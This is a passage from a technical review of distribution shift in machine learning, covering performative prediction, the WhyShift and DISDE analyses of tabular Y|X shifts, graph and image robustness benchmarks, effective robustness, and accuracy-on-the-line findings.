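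The result covers any method that learns only from the expert's data and produces a smooth, deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Simchowitz and colleagues identified ways to avoid it, including recordings that cover a wider range of states and policies that commit to several actions at once. They argue that this helps explain why such policies have worked in robotics.

Language models also generate their output step by step, so the same reasoning could apply to them, but only measurement can show how their errors grow. The bounds allow anything from one lost step in 100 to all 100, depending on whether a mistake is recoverable.

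### Predictions that change their own target

Shifts that a model causes by changing the world have their own theory. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a developer repeatedly deploys a model, waits for the world to react and retrains on the new data. If the deployed model has parameters θ, the next round picks the parameters that are best for data from D(θ), the distribution map from the previous section. The process can settle only at a stable point, where the model is already the best one for the data it produces.

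Their condition for this compares the strength of the world's reaction with the shape of the loss. Let s be the sensitivity of the distribution map: changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most s units, measured as the average distance that probability has to travel. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary, and let β now stand for how quickly the slope of the loss can change as either the data or the parameters vary. If

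s < γ/β

then there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most sβ/γ. A weak reaction fades away over the rounds, and a strong one can feed on itself.

Take a model that predicts a single number θ, and suppose that the average outcome is 1 + kθ. A forecast of house prices might work like this, if buyers bid more when the forecast is high. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction is the average, so retraining follows the rule

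new θ = 1 + k × old θ

For this loss γ = β, so the condition reduces to |k| < 1. Starting from θ = 0:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 |
| k = 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | 7.44 |

With k = 0.5, the prediction settles at 2, where the average outcome is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With k = 1.2, the prediction grows without limit and passes 180 by round 20. A stable point still exists at θ = −5, but retraining from any other starting point moves away from it, and the gap grows by 20% every round. In each round the model fits the latest data as well as possible, but deploying it makes that fit out of date.

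More cautious retraining, in which the developer moves θ only halfway towards the new average each time, helps in some cases. With k = 1.2 the gap still grows, but by 10% a round instead of 20%. When predictions are self-defeating, like the readmission warnings in the previous section, k is negative. With k = −1.5, full retraining overshoots the stable point at 0.4 by more each round. Moving halfway gives the sequence 0, 0.5, 0.375, 0.406, which converges quickly.

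A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest performative risk. In the example with k = 0.5, suppose that the variance of the outcome is 0.2θ, so it rises with the prediction. At the stable point, θ = 2, the model predicts the average correctly and its expected squared error is 0.4. At θ = 1.6, the average outcome is 1.8, so the prediction is too low by 0.2, but the expected squared error is 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36. A developer who minimised performative risk would choose the biased prediction because it makes outcomes easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under their conditions, the stable and optimal points lie close together when the sensitivity is small, so developers then have limited reason to bias their predictions.

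Applying the condition requires knowing s, which can't be estimated from a single deployment, however much data it provides. In the linear example, two deployments are enough. If the average outcome is 1 when θ = 0 and 1.5 when θ = 1, then k = 0.5. This assumes that nothing else changed between the two deployments and that people had finished reacting. The map D(θ) depends only on the current model, so the original condition doesn't cover cases where people respond slowly or earlier models still affect outcomes.

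## Natural-data benchmarks in which the right answer changes

The proofs describe what a Y|X shift could do to a model. To find out how often such shifts occur, researchers train a model on data from one place or year and test it on data from another. The drop in accuracy is easy to measure, but it is harder to tell whether accuracy fell because the cases became more difficult or because the right answers changed.

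*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced WhyShift, a benchmark of five tabular datasets. Three come from US census surveys, where a model must predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a young adult lives at the same address as a year ago, or whether somebody on a low income has public health insurance. In the other two, the model must predict whether a taxi ride will exceed 30 minutes and whether a road accident will cause a long delay. Models are trained on data from one state, city or year (the source) and tested on data from others (the targets). Liu and colleagues ran 22 methods with up to 200 configurations each per source-target pair, for a total of more than 86,000 configurations.

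### Splitting a drop in accuracy

To explain each drop, they used DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), which Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) introduced in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. The link between inputs and labels can only be compared at inputs that occur in both the source and the target. DISDE therefore defines a shared distribution of inputs,

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

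where p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the source and the target, and ∝ means "is proportional to". An input counts for a lot if it is common in both and for almost nothing if it is rare in either. The method then gets from source accuracy to target accuracy in three steps:

1. Keep the source labels, and change the mix of inputs from source to shared. Any loss is due to X shift: the target has more of the cases that were already hard.
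2. Keep the shared mix, and replace the source labels with target labels. Any loss is due to Y|X shift.
3. Keep the target labels, and change the mix from shared to target. Any loss is again due to X shift, this time from inputs that the source rarely contained.

Suppose high earners used to make up 80% of a bank's applicants and now make up 20%. The model still approves high earners and refuses everyone else. The repayment rate has fallen from 90% to 80% among high earners and risen from 20% to 30% among the others. The formula gives both groups 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.16, so each group makes up half of the shared distribution.

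| Mix of applicants | Repayment rates | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source: 80% high earners | Old | 88% |
| Shared: 50% high earners | Old | 85% |
| Shared: 50% high earners | New | 75% |
| Target: 20% high earners | New | 72% |

Accuracy falls by 16 points, of which 10 come from the middle step, so the Y|X share is 63%.

With many columns, counting how often each input occurs isn't feasible, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the samples are equally large, each case is weighted by the classifier's probability that it came from the other sample. The cases that the classifier can't reliably tell apart make up the shared distribution. DISDE needs labels from the target, so it can diagnose a Y|X shift only after those labels arrive.

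Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts with known causes. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without education as an input, then used it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and DISDE attributed much of the loss to Y|X shift. Adding education as an input raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, they trained only on people aged 25 or under and tested on people of all ages. DISDE correctly attributed the loss to X shift, mainly the third step. When the training data included older people but over-represented young people, the first step accounted for more of the loss, and giving the older people more weight in training raised target accuracy from 69% to 80%.

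A Y|X share can be read as a proportion of the total loss only if all the steps change accuracy in the same direction. Suppose that in the bank example only the high earners changed, with their repayment rate falling to 40%. The final accuracy is still 72%, but the three steps are now a loss of 3 points, a loss of 25 and a gain of 12. The net loss is 16 points, so the Y|X share is 25/16, or 156%.

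A large Y|X share can also occur when the best prediction hasn't changed. In the first version of the example, outcomes have become less predictable, but most high earners still repay and most others still default, so retraining on income group would not reduce the error. To distinguish these cases, Liu and colleagues also report relative regret, which is the source-trained model's target error divided by the lowest target error a model of the same type could reach, minus one. The regret is zero in the first version and 17% in the second, where the bank would do better to refuse everyone.

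DISDE can also understate a conceptual shift that comes with new kinds of cases. If the rule changes only for inputs that were rare in the source, the loss appears in the third step and DISDE counts it as X shift.

### How common Y|X shifts were

Relative regret was small in five comparisons that researchers often use to test robustness on tabular data, such as training on white men and testing on non-white women in an older census dataset. A method could do well on these comparisons without being tested on much Y|X shift.

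In WhyShift, by contrast, most of the large performance drops between places came mainly from Y|X shift, a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs. Liu and colleagues decomposed the drops of XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees. Y|X shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs of places where performance fell by more than 8 percentage points, and for over 60% of the drop in 70.2% of them.

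The paper's introduction gives 80% for what looks like the same quantity, and both passages put the number of pairs at 169. The higher figure can't be a share of 169, because 147 pairs would be 87.0% and 148 would be 87.6%. According to an appendix, 169 is the number of all pairs in the main settings, including those with small drops. The two percentages fit 41 and 33 pairs out of 47, or twice those numbers out of 94. The 80% probably comes from a wider count in the appendix, which covers all 22 settings in the benchmark and uses a lower cut-off of 5 points. Its rows add up to 280 of 350 pairs, exactly 80%. One row must be wrong, since it lists 31 pairs for a source that has 13 targets. Without that row, the share is 85%.

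Despite the confusion, Y|X shift was still the main cause of roughly four in five or more of the large drops in this benchmark. However, the pairs are far from independent, because dozens share a source state and most come from one census survey.

X shift instead dominated every large drop between years. In the accident data, it also dominated most of the large drops for three of the four source states. Liu and colleagues conjecture that Y|X shifts are common in tables because important columns are missing, which is the hidden-variable explanation from the theory. The accident data fit this conjecture because they have 47 input columns, more than any other dataset, while the income data have nine. However, one dataset can't establish it.

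### Puerto Rico and the constructed age shift

The clearest contrast in WhyShift is between two income-prediction tasks whose source data come from California. One uses Puerto Rico as the target. For the other, Liu and colleagues kept the target in California and created an age shift, with people of about 25 or younger making up 80% of the source and older people making up 80% of the target. The labelling rule could hardly have changed, since both groups came from the same survey and age was one of the inputs. As expected, DISDE gave a Y|X share of 0%.

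The table also shows R² across all configurations of the 22 methods. R² is the proportion of the variation in target accuracy that a linear fit on source accuracy explains.

| Task, source and target | Drop, in points | Y\|X share | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Taxi, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
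| Insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income, younger to older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

In the age shift, the model with the best source accuracy was usually a good choice for the target, but source accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues present this as a limit on "accuracy on the line", the straight-line relationship between source and target accuracy that other researchers had reported, mostly for images.

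The two settings with little Y|X shift have the highest R², but among the other five, a larger Y|X share doesn't go with a lower R². Of these five, the taxi task has both the largest share and the highest R², while the accident task has the smallest share and an R² near zero. A developer therefore can't judge how far to trust source accuracy from the Y|X share alone.

Puerto Rico also shows how badly a model can do when the best answer changes. XGBoost was right 81.4% of the time in California and 71.7% in Puerto Rico. But 89.4% of the people in the Puerto Rican data earned no more than $50,000, compared with 58.9% in California. Predicting a low income for everybody in Puerto Rico would therefore have beaten all 22 methods, the best of which reached 73.6%. Adding a column for English proficiency removed most of the drop, but accuracy was still only 79.7%, and the same column made no significant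 difference in South Dakota.

Part of this change may be label shift, meaning that high incomes are rarer in Puerto Rico. DISDE in its usual form can't measure how much, because label shift also changes P(Y|X) and is therefore counted in the middle step. Cai and colleagues note that replacing X with Y turns the method into a test for label shift.

### How the methods ranked

Besides the tree ensembles such as XGBoost, WhyShift includes methods designed for robustness or fairness. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model for the worst case over a set of distributions near the source. Fairness methods make a model treat groups, such as men and women, more alike. The table gives target accuracy for one or two members of each family, with plain logistic regression for comparison. The DRO column shows χ²-DRO, named after its measure of distance between distributions. The fairness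 column shows a method that adjusts a trained model's decisions to even out its errors between groups.

| Task and target | Logistic regression | XGBoost | χ²-DRO | Fairness thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, Puerto Rico | 73.2 | 71.7 | 73.2 | 73.6 |
| Address, Hawaii | 76.9 | 71.2 | 78.4 | 69.9 |
| Taxi, Bogotá | 73.7 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 54.3 |
| Insurance, Louisiana | 66.3 | 70.1 | 60.9 | 68.2 |
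| Accidents, Oregon | 67.7 | 65.4 | 64.0 | 64.5 |
| Insurance, 2017 | 66.7 | 71.6 | 64.2 | 71.7 |
| Income, older people | 81.5 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 78.3 |

The fairness method ranked first of 22 methods in Puerto Rico and last, by 17 points, in Bogotá. In the taxi task, the groups were hours of the day, an unusual choice for a fairness method. The method was also among the weakest on the California source data, so a developer who selected by source accuracy would have rejected it for Puerto Rico.

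DRO's apparent win in Hawaii may be less impressive than it looks, because one DRO variant's results are what one would expect from a model that gives everyone the same answer. That variant scored 78.6% in Hawaii with no measurable spread over ten runs, and it did better there than in Mississippi, where it was trained.

Liu and colleagues describe tree ensembles as competitive because they were among the top three families in six of the seven settings, a modest achievement given that there were only five families. In four of the five settings where Y|X shift dominated, the best of three basic methods (logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network) beat the best tree ensemble, though only narrowly in Puerto Rico. The tree ensembles fitted the source better in all four. This resembles Nguyen and colleagues' result that fitting the source more closely can hurt under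 a strong Y|X shift, although their theory concerns the amount of data and this comparison is between methods.

The comparison between families of methods is also uneven because the DRO methods ran on neural networks and the fairness methods on XGBoost, so a difference between them could come from the underlying model. The team's August 2025 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), addressed this problem and extended the work to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Y|X shifts were still the most common kind, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of underlying model and the tuning affected DRO's performance more than the size or shape of the set of distributions it guarded against.

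### Other tabular benchmarks

Zeng, Liu and colleagues, in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, analysed 7,650 pairs from three tabular datasets and again found Y|X shifts more prevalent. This is probably not a large independent replication, because the pairs appear to come from WhyShift's census tasks. Those tasks cover 51 areas, which form 51 × 50 = 2,550 ordered pairs, and three such tasks give exactly 7,650. Two of the four researchers also worked on WhyShift. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) applies the decomposition to tests of TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tables.

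TableShift covers more fields, with 15 binary classification tasks from finance, education, public policy, healthcare and civic participation, each with its own shift. In the health-insurance task, for instance, disability status separates the source data from the target data. The splits come from practice and weren't designed to isolate one kind of shift, so each task can mix several.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) concludes that better source accuracy is likely to bring better target accuracy, and that robustness to label shift may narrow the gap between the two. The first conclusion is compatible with WhyShift, although it seems to contradict it, because an average tendency across 15 tasks can hold even if the relationship is very loose in a task like Puerto Rico. The second conclusion could even describe some of the same shifts, because DISDE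 counts label shift under Y|X.

TabFSBench trains a model on the full table and then removes columns at test time: one at a time, the most or least relevant, or some at random. The shift is known because the benchmark creates it. The model has less information, but the correct answer for each person stays the same, so this isn't a conceptual shift. A TabFSBench model fails because it relied on columns that were later removed, whereas the WhyShift model never had the education column and failed in West Virginia because how the remaining columns related to the correct answer depended on education.

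### Graphs with both kinds of shift

A fair comparison of covariate and concept shifts should use the same data for both. Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to make this possible in *GOOD* for graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds. They took 11 datasets, eight of them real, and chose one or two features in each that should be irrelevant to the label. For each of the resulting 17 features, they made three versions of the data: one with a covariate shift, one with a concept shift and one with no shift.

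One dataset turns handwritten digits into coloured graphs. In the covariate version, the target digits have a colour that never occurs in the source. In the concept version, each colour goes with one digit in the source, but colour and digit are unrelated in the target. A model that learned to classify digits by colour will fail there, even though the correct label for each digit shape has not changed.

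This is a spurious correlation, and calling it a concept shift stretches the strict definition. Gui and colleagues assume that some features of the input fully determine the label and that this rule never changes, so P(Y|X) can't change either if X is the whole input. The probability of a label given the colour alone does change. Gui and colleagues also acknowledge that their concept shifts inevitably change P(X).

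They could not recolour real data, so they created the correlation by selection. Each molecule entered a given part of the dataset with a probability that depended on its label and on the chosen feature, such as its size. The shift is therefore artificial, although the molecules are natural. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) criticises this reliance on synthetic data, added features or screening, and offers shifts that work on any graph dataset without modifying it. The drawback is that nobody knows which kind of shift results.

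With ordinary training, the gap between source and target scores was larger under the covariate shift for 11 of the 17 features and larger under the concept shift for the other six. These counts can't show which kind of shift is harder, because the designers chose how strong to make each shift.

Comparing methods is more useful. In predicting whether a molecule inhibits HIV, with molecule size as the chosen feature, a graph method called DIR scored 72.6 on the concept-shift target, compared with 63.3 for ordinary training. On the covariate-shift target, DIR scored 57.1 and ordinary training 59.9. A benchmark with only one of these shifts would have made DIR look either very good or slightly harmful. DIR didn't help with every concept shift either. On the coloured digits, it scored 22.7, compared with 42.9 for ordinary training.

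For all those scores, Gui and colleagues used a separate set of shifted data to choose when to stop training. When they used source data instead, ordinary training scored 44.8 rather than 63.3 on the same concept-shift HIV task. That 18.5-point drop is twice the advantage of DIR.

### Changes over years

Yao and colleagues designed Wild-Time (2022) around changes over time in several real-world settings. Data from different years will differ, but whether the inputs changed or the relationship between inputs and labels did (Y|X shift) has to be measured. In WhyShift's insurance task, for example, only 13% of the drop in performance between 2010 and 2017 came from Y|X shift. Changes in the population accounted for more of the drop than changes in the link between people's circumstances and their insurance.

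Liu and colleagues describe Wild-Time inconsistently. In their introduction they list it among benchmarks that focus only on X shifts, but in an appendix they say that such benchmarks don't specify their shifts or investigate them in depth. If the second claim is right, no one can yet say that Wild-Time contains only X shifts, or that WILDS, an earlier collection of real-world shifts, ignores concept shift, as Gui and colleagues state.

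### Whether images and text differ

Liu and colleagues also claim that strong Y|X shifts are rarer in images and text. They reason, plausibly, that a person who labels a photograph sees the same pixels as the model, so the input usually contains everything that determines the label, whereas the census columns leave out most of what determines an income. Zeng and colleagues also state that X shifts dominate in image data. But all 7,650 of their pairs are tabular, and Liu and colleagues decomposed no images or text.

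Cai and colleagues tested one image dataset, for identifying the use of land or buildings from satellite pictures. The source pictures date from before 2013 and the target pictures from 2016 or later, and the two sets have a different balance of world regions. For a network with ordinary training, X shift explained most of the drop in performance. This supports the claim, although Cai and colleagues compared the features the network had extracted rather than the raw pixels.

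A repeat of the test used domain-adversarial training to make source and target features look alike. The X part of the performance drop shrank as intended, but the Y|X part grew, as the theory had predicted could happen, and the network did no better on the target than before. The pictures and their labels were the same in both tests, so whether a drop counts as Y|X shift depends partly on what the network keeps from its input.

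The type of data probably matters less than where the label comes from. If a person could determine the label from the input alone, a Y|X shift requires people to change their labeling standards, which is rare for cats and dogs. If the label depends on something outside the input, text can undergo these shifts as tabular data does, as with the unwanted newsletters and the question about Messi's team. Testing image classifiers on new photographs of the same animals would not reveal such shifts.

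### No cascades in fixed data

None of the benchmarks described here tests a cascading shift, because their designers fix the target data before anyone trains a model. Feedback may well have shaped some of the taxi records, for example if drivers followed a navigation system into a traffic jam, but the tables don't show which rides it affected. Liu and colleagues leave out imitation learning because its shifts are covariate shifts.

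## Comparisons of many models: when robustness gains transfer

WhyShift compared methods on tabular data in which the right answers often changed from place to place. The largest comparisons of models use photographs, for which the right answers mostly stay the same. These comparisons help show whether making a model more robust to one shift also helps it cope with others. The published answers range from "hardly ever" to "usually", and much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as a gain in robustness.

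### What the standard benchmarks hold fixed

The simplest tests damage ordinary photographs with noise, blur, artificial fog or heavy compression, and keep the old labels.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, also tested models on unaltered photographs. They evaluated 204 models trained for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 test conditions. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a new test set collected using the original method, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. For natural shifts, they used only test sets whose labels people had thoroughly checked, which excludes conceptual shift. Humans do about as well on ImageNetV2 as on the original, so label errors don't explain a model's lower accuracy there.

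Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, gathered ten datasets from real applications, such as finding tumours in tissue slides from different hospitals. They treat the data as a mixture of domains, where a domain might be one hospital:

P_source = Σ_d q_d P_d and P_target = Σ_d q′_d P_d

Each domain d has a fixed distribution P_d of inputs and labels, and only the domain weights change, from q in the source to q′ in the target. In a subpopulation shift, every target domain occurs in the source, whereas in domain generalisation the target domains are new.

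Y|X can shift between domains even when each P_d is fixed, because the formula doesn't require domains to share a labelling rule. For tumours they presumably do share one. But in another WILDS task, estimating wealth from satellite images, the same kind of roof could go with different levels of wealth in different countries.

Koh and colleagues also kept only datasets in which the shift caused a large drop in accuracy. They left out others, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations, because performance hardly fell. WILDS therefore can't show how often natural shifts harm performance.

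### Effective robustness

A model that is more accurate on ordinary photographs is usually more accurate on shifted ones too. A higher target score may therefore show only that the model is better in general. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the source and target accuracy of model f, and β(x) is the target accuracy expected of a standard model with source accuracy x. β was estimated by fitting a straight line to the standard models' accuracies on logit axes, which show the log odds of a correct prediction.

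In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. Suppose that the shift halves a standard model's odds of being right. At 80% accuracy, the odds drop from 4 to 1 down to 2 to 1, so the expected target accuracy is 66.7%. At 90%, they drop from 9 to 1 down to 4.5 to 1, so the expected target accuracy is 81.8%.

| Source accuracy | Expected target accuracy | Actual target accuracy | Effective robustness |
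|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66.7% | 75% | +8.3 points |
| 90% | 81.8% | 76% | −5.8 points |

The second model is still the better choice for a user because it is more accurate on the target. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in target accuracy that an intervention causes. Effective and relative robustness can have opposite signs. On one test with video frames, models trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool them) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 networks among them, a common design, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the target than ResNet-50 networks without this training.

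Another limitation is that effective robustness compares models with one another, so a score of zero does not mean that a conceptual shift did no damage. If the right answers changed and every model lost 20 points, the whole line would drop and no model would appear fragile.

### What the ImageNet testbed showed in 2020

Robustness to artificial damage was a poor predictor of robustness to new photographs. Among nonstandard models, the correlation between effective robustness on image corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was 0.24. For adversarial attacks it was −0.05. Taori and colleagues concluded that most techniques gave no robustness to the natural shifts they tested.

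The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, and the gains were small. One model trained on Google's collection of 300 million images dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another model trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, so quantity alone can't explain the gains. Training on smaller random samples of ImageNet lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness. Variety could explain the gains, although the sampling experiments did not test datasets larger than ImageNet.

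Some robustness gains did transfer to ImageNet-R, a dataset of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, so "little or no transfer" is too strong for that dataset. A combination of two methods that train on artificially altered images reached an effective robustness of 11.2 points on it, and one adversarially trained model reached 22.7. Training on artificially altered images can evidently prepare a model for some natural shifts but not others.

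Later work supports the emphasis on data. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) notes that CLIP, a model trained on a huge range of images with text, did much better on several ImageNet variants than other models with the same source accuracy, and cites research that attributed this mainly to the diversity of its training data. The gap between artificial and natural shifts also appears when estimating a model's target accuracy without labels. *ODP Bench* (2025) compares methods for doing this and finds that most do well on corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts.

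### Accuracy on the line

The straight line used to define effective robustness is itself an empirical finding. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted source against target accuracy for a range of shifts. Nearest-neighbour methods, random forests and deep networks often fell on the same line. Models given more training, or more data of the same kind, changed in accuracy but stayed on the line.

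| Source and target | R² of the line |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) to a newly collected version | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures, earlier to later years | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 with noise that has the same covariance as the photographs | 0.93 |
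| CIFAR-10 with ordinary Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

The tumour slides from WILDS showed no linear relationship between source accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital. Models with 95% source accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why lines occur. The label y is +1 or −1, and an input with d measurements is y times a fixed vector plus noise of standard deviation σ. The shift multiplies the fixed vector by a, adds a displacement of size b in a random direction, and multiplies the noise by c. Write z for the number of standard deviations that corresponds to an accuracy under the normal curve, so z = 1 means 84.1% and z = 2 means 97.7%. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of the displacement, with probability at least 1 − δ,

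| z_target − (a/c) z_source | ≤ (b/cσ) √(2 log(2/δ) / d)

With a = 0.7 and c = 1, a model at 84.1% should fall to 75.8%, and one at 97.7% to 91.9%. If b = 0.5, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05 as well, the departure from the line is at most 0.004 on the z scale with 100,000 measurements per input, but could be 0.43 with ten.

The models fall so close to the line because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost at right angles to whatever the classifier relies on. Miller and colleagues note that the line can break if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. A spurious correlation that reverses can also break it, without an adversary, because the shift is along exactly the feature that the models have learned to use.

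### Tests that leave a shortcut intact

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which may label any animal on grass a cow. Suppose 90% of the source photographs have the usual background. A model that uses only the animal is right 80% of the time on any background, and a model that uses only the background is right whenever it is the usual one. A third model uses the background for a random half of the photographs.

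| What the model looks at | Source, 90% usual backgrounds | Target, 85% usual | Target, 50% usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Each, half of the time | 85% | 82.5% | 65% |
| Background only | 90% | 85% | 50% |

On the target with 85% usual backgrounds, the three models' accuracy rises with their accuracy on the source, and the model that relies most on the background scores highest. A developer who used this benchmark to test for shortcuts would choose that model. The order reverses only when the share of usual backgrounds falls below 80%, where the background becomes a less reliable cue than the animal.

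Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, prove a general version of this. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that a strong positive line should not appear when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states the requirement that the misleading correlation reverse in the target or become sufficiently weak. Most of the leading benchmarks that Salaudeen and colleagues audited still showed accuracy on the line. They recommend looking for data in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, has broken the usual associations.

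Other researchers had noticed the same gap. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates diversity shift, where new kinds of input appear, from correlation shift, and notes that much of the research had used datasets dominated by diversity shift. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that the satellite benchmark in WILDS tests models on images from later years and doesn't reverse the correlations in its training data.

A strong rising line suggests that the shift left the shortcut useful, but a missing line doesn't show that a benchmark tests for shortcuts. For example, Gaussian noise destroyed the line for CIFAR-10 without any reversed correlation. Wrong training labels can also affect the line. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models classified coloured handwritten digits whose colour was a weaker clue in the target than in the source. Source and target accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong,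 but at higher noise levels the better source models did worse on the target. On satellite images with noisy labels and a built-in misleading correlation, the rising line returned when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports experiments in which models trained in the ordinary way did worse than chance after an extreme correlation reversed. Methods designed for new domains significantly outperformed ordinary training only in such extreme cases, and even then they did far worse than a model trained without the spurious correlation.

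Calling a benchmark "misspecified" is fair only if it was meant to expose shortcuts. Koh and colleagues chose theirs for realism, and a defender could reply that if a realistic benchmark contains no harmful reversals, that is evidence they are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) answer in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that an overall score can hide the photographs on which the shortcut fails. In the target with 85% usual backgrounds, the background-only model gets all of the other 15% wrong, while the animal-only model gets 80% of them right.

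Salaudeen and colleagues searched widely used benchmarks for subsets in which higher source accuracy goes with lower target accuracy. They found such subsets across these benchmarks, and some made up more than half of the standard target set. Because the search might turn up some subsets by chance, their size and semantic coherence are stronger evidence than their existence. Even so, the finding weakens the inference that harmful shortcuts are absent when target accuracy rises with source accuracy.

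Text benchmarks have the same problem. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied five shortcuts that models can take when answering questions about a passage, such as picking an answer that shares words with the question, or picking the first name in the passage when the question begins with "who". They measured reliance on each shortcut as the relative drop in accuracy on questions where it doesn't apply, and checked whether scores on other question-answering datasets reflected that reliance.

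The datasets varied enormously in how well they measured robustness to shortcuts. Some were worse indicators of it than ordinary test questions from the source dataset. This is partly because the source and target datasets share shortcuts. If the answer usually contains words from the question in both datasets, a model that relies on this pattern can score well on the target dataset without understanding the text.

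### When gains on one shift carried over to others

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) reported more hopeful results in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They compared 26 algorithms on 168 source-target pairs, using more than 100,000 models, and found that a method that helps with one kind of shift tends to help with others.

Jeon and colleagues built 165 of the pairs from five datasets whose images have labelled attributes. In the simplest dataset, the model must name an object's shape, and the other attributes are the object's colour, its size and the background colour. One shift creates a spurious correlation, for example by making nearly all squares in the source red and nearly all hearts blue. Another makes one colour rare in the source, and a third leaves it out. They also applied these shifts together, to different attributes. In the target, every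 combination of attribute values always appears equally often.

Combinations of shifts were harder on average, but adding either of the other shifts to the spurious correlation lowered accuracy very little. The target distribution in these tests removes the correlation altogether, so they avoid the weakness that Salaudeen and colleagues found in other benchmarks.

Labels keep their meaning in all 165 constructed pairs. For example, a heart is still labelled a heart when its colour changes. The other three pairs come from WILDS and involve animal species, land use and tumours, where the categories are also the same in source and target. The finding doesn't conflict with the weak correlations between source and target accuracy in WhyShift, because it doesn't cover shifts in which the right answer changes.

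However, this can't explain the disagreement with the 2020 ImageNet study, because the natural shifts in that study also left the labels unchanged. A better explanation is how robustness was measured. Jeon and colleagues measured how much each method raised target accuracy above that of ResNet18, a small standard network, without subtracting what a gain in source accuracy would predict. A method that improved accuracy in general would therefore look robust. The best-performing methods, which randomly altered the training images, also raised accuracy when there was no shift. Some of the source datasets had fewer than 100 images, which left plenty of room for general improvement.

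The real datasets give another reason for caution. "Pretrained" in the table means that the network had first learned from ImageNet.

| Method, all using ResNet18 | Constructed, from scratch | Real, from scratch | Constructed, pretrained | Real, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4 | 53.9 | 81.5 | 61.6 |
| AutoAugment (altered images) | 69.7 | 52.2 | 85.9 | 70.3 |
| L2D (learned alterations) | 66.4 | 52.7 | 82.6 | 68.2 |
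| PnD (removes detected biases) | 68.2 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 60.3 |

Without pretraining, ten methods beat ordinary training on the constructed shifts, but only one of them also beat it on the real shifts, by half a point. Most of the differences on real data are small compared with their margins of error, so they don't show that the methods did harm, but the gains from the constructed shifts did not carry over. With pretraining, all six methods that beat ordinary training on the constructed shifts also beat it on the real ones. So did seven of the ten that had lost to it on the constructed shifts, so success on those shifts was a weak guide to success on real ones even with pretraining.

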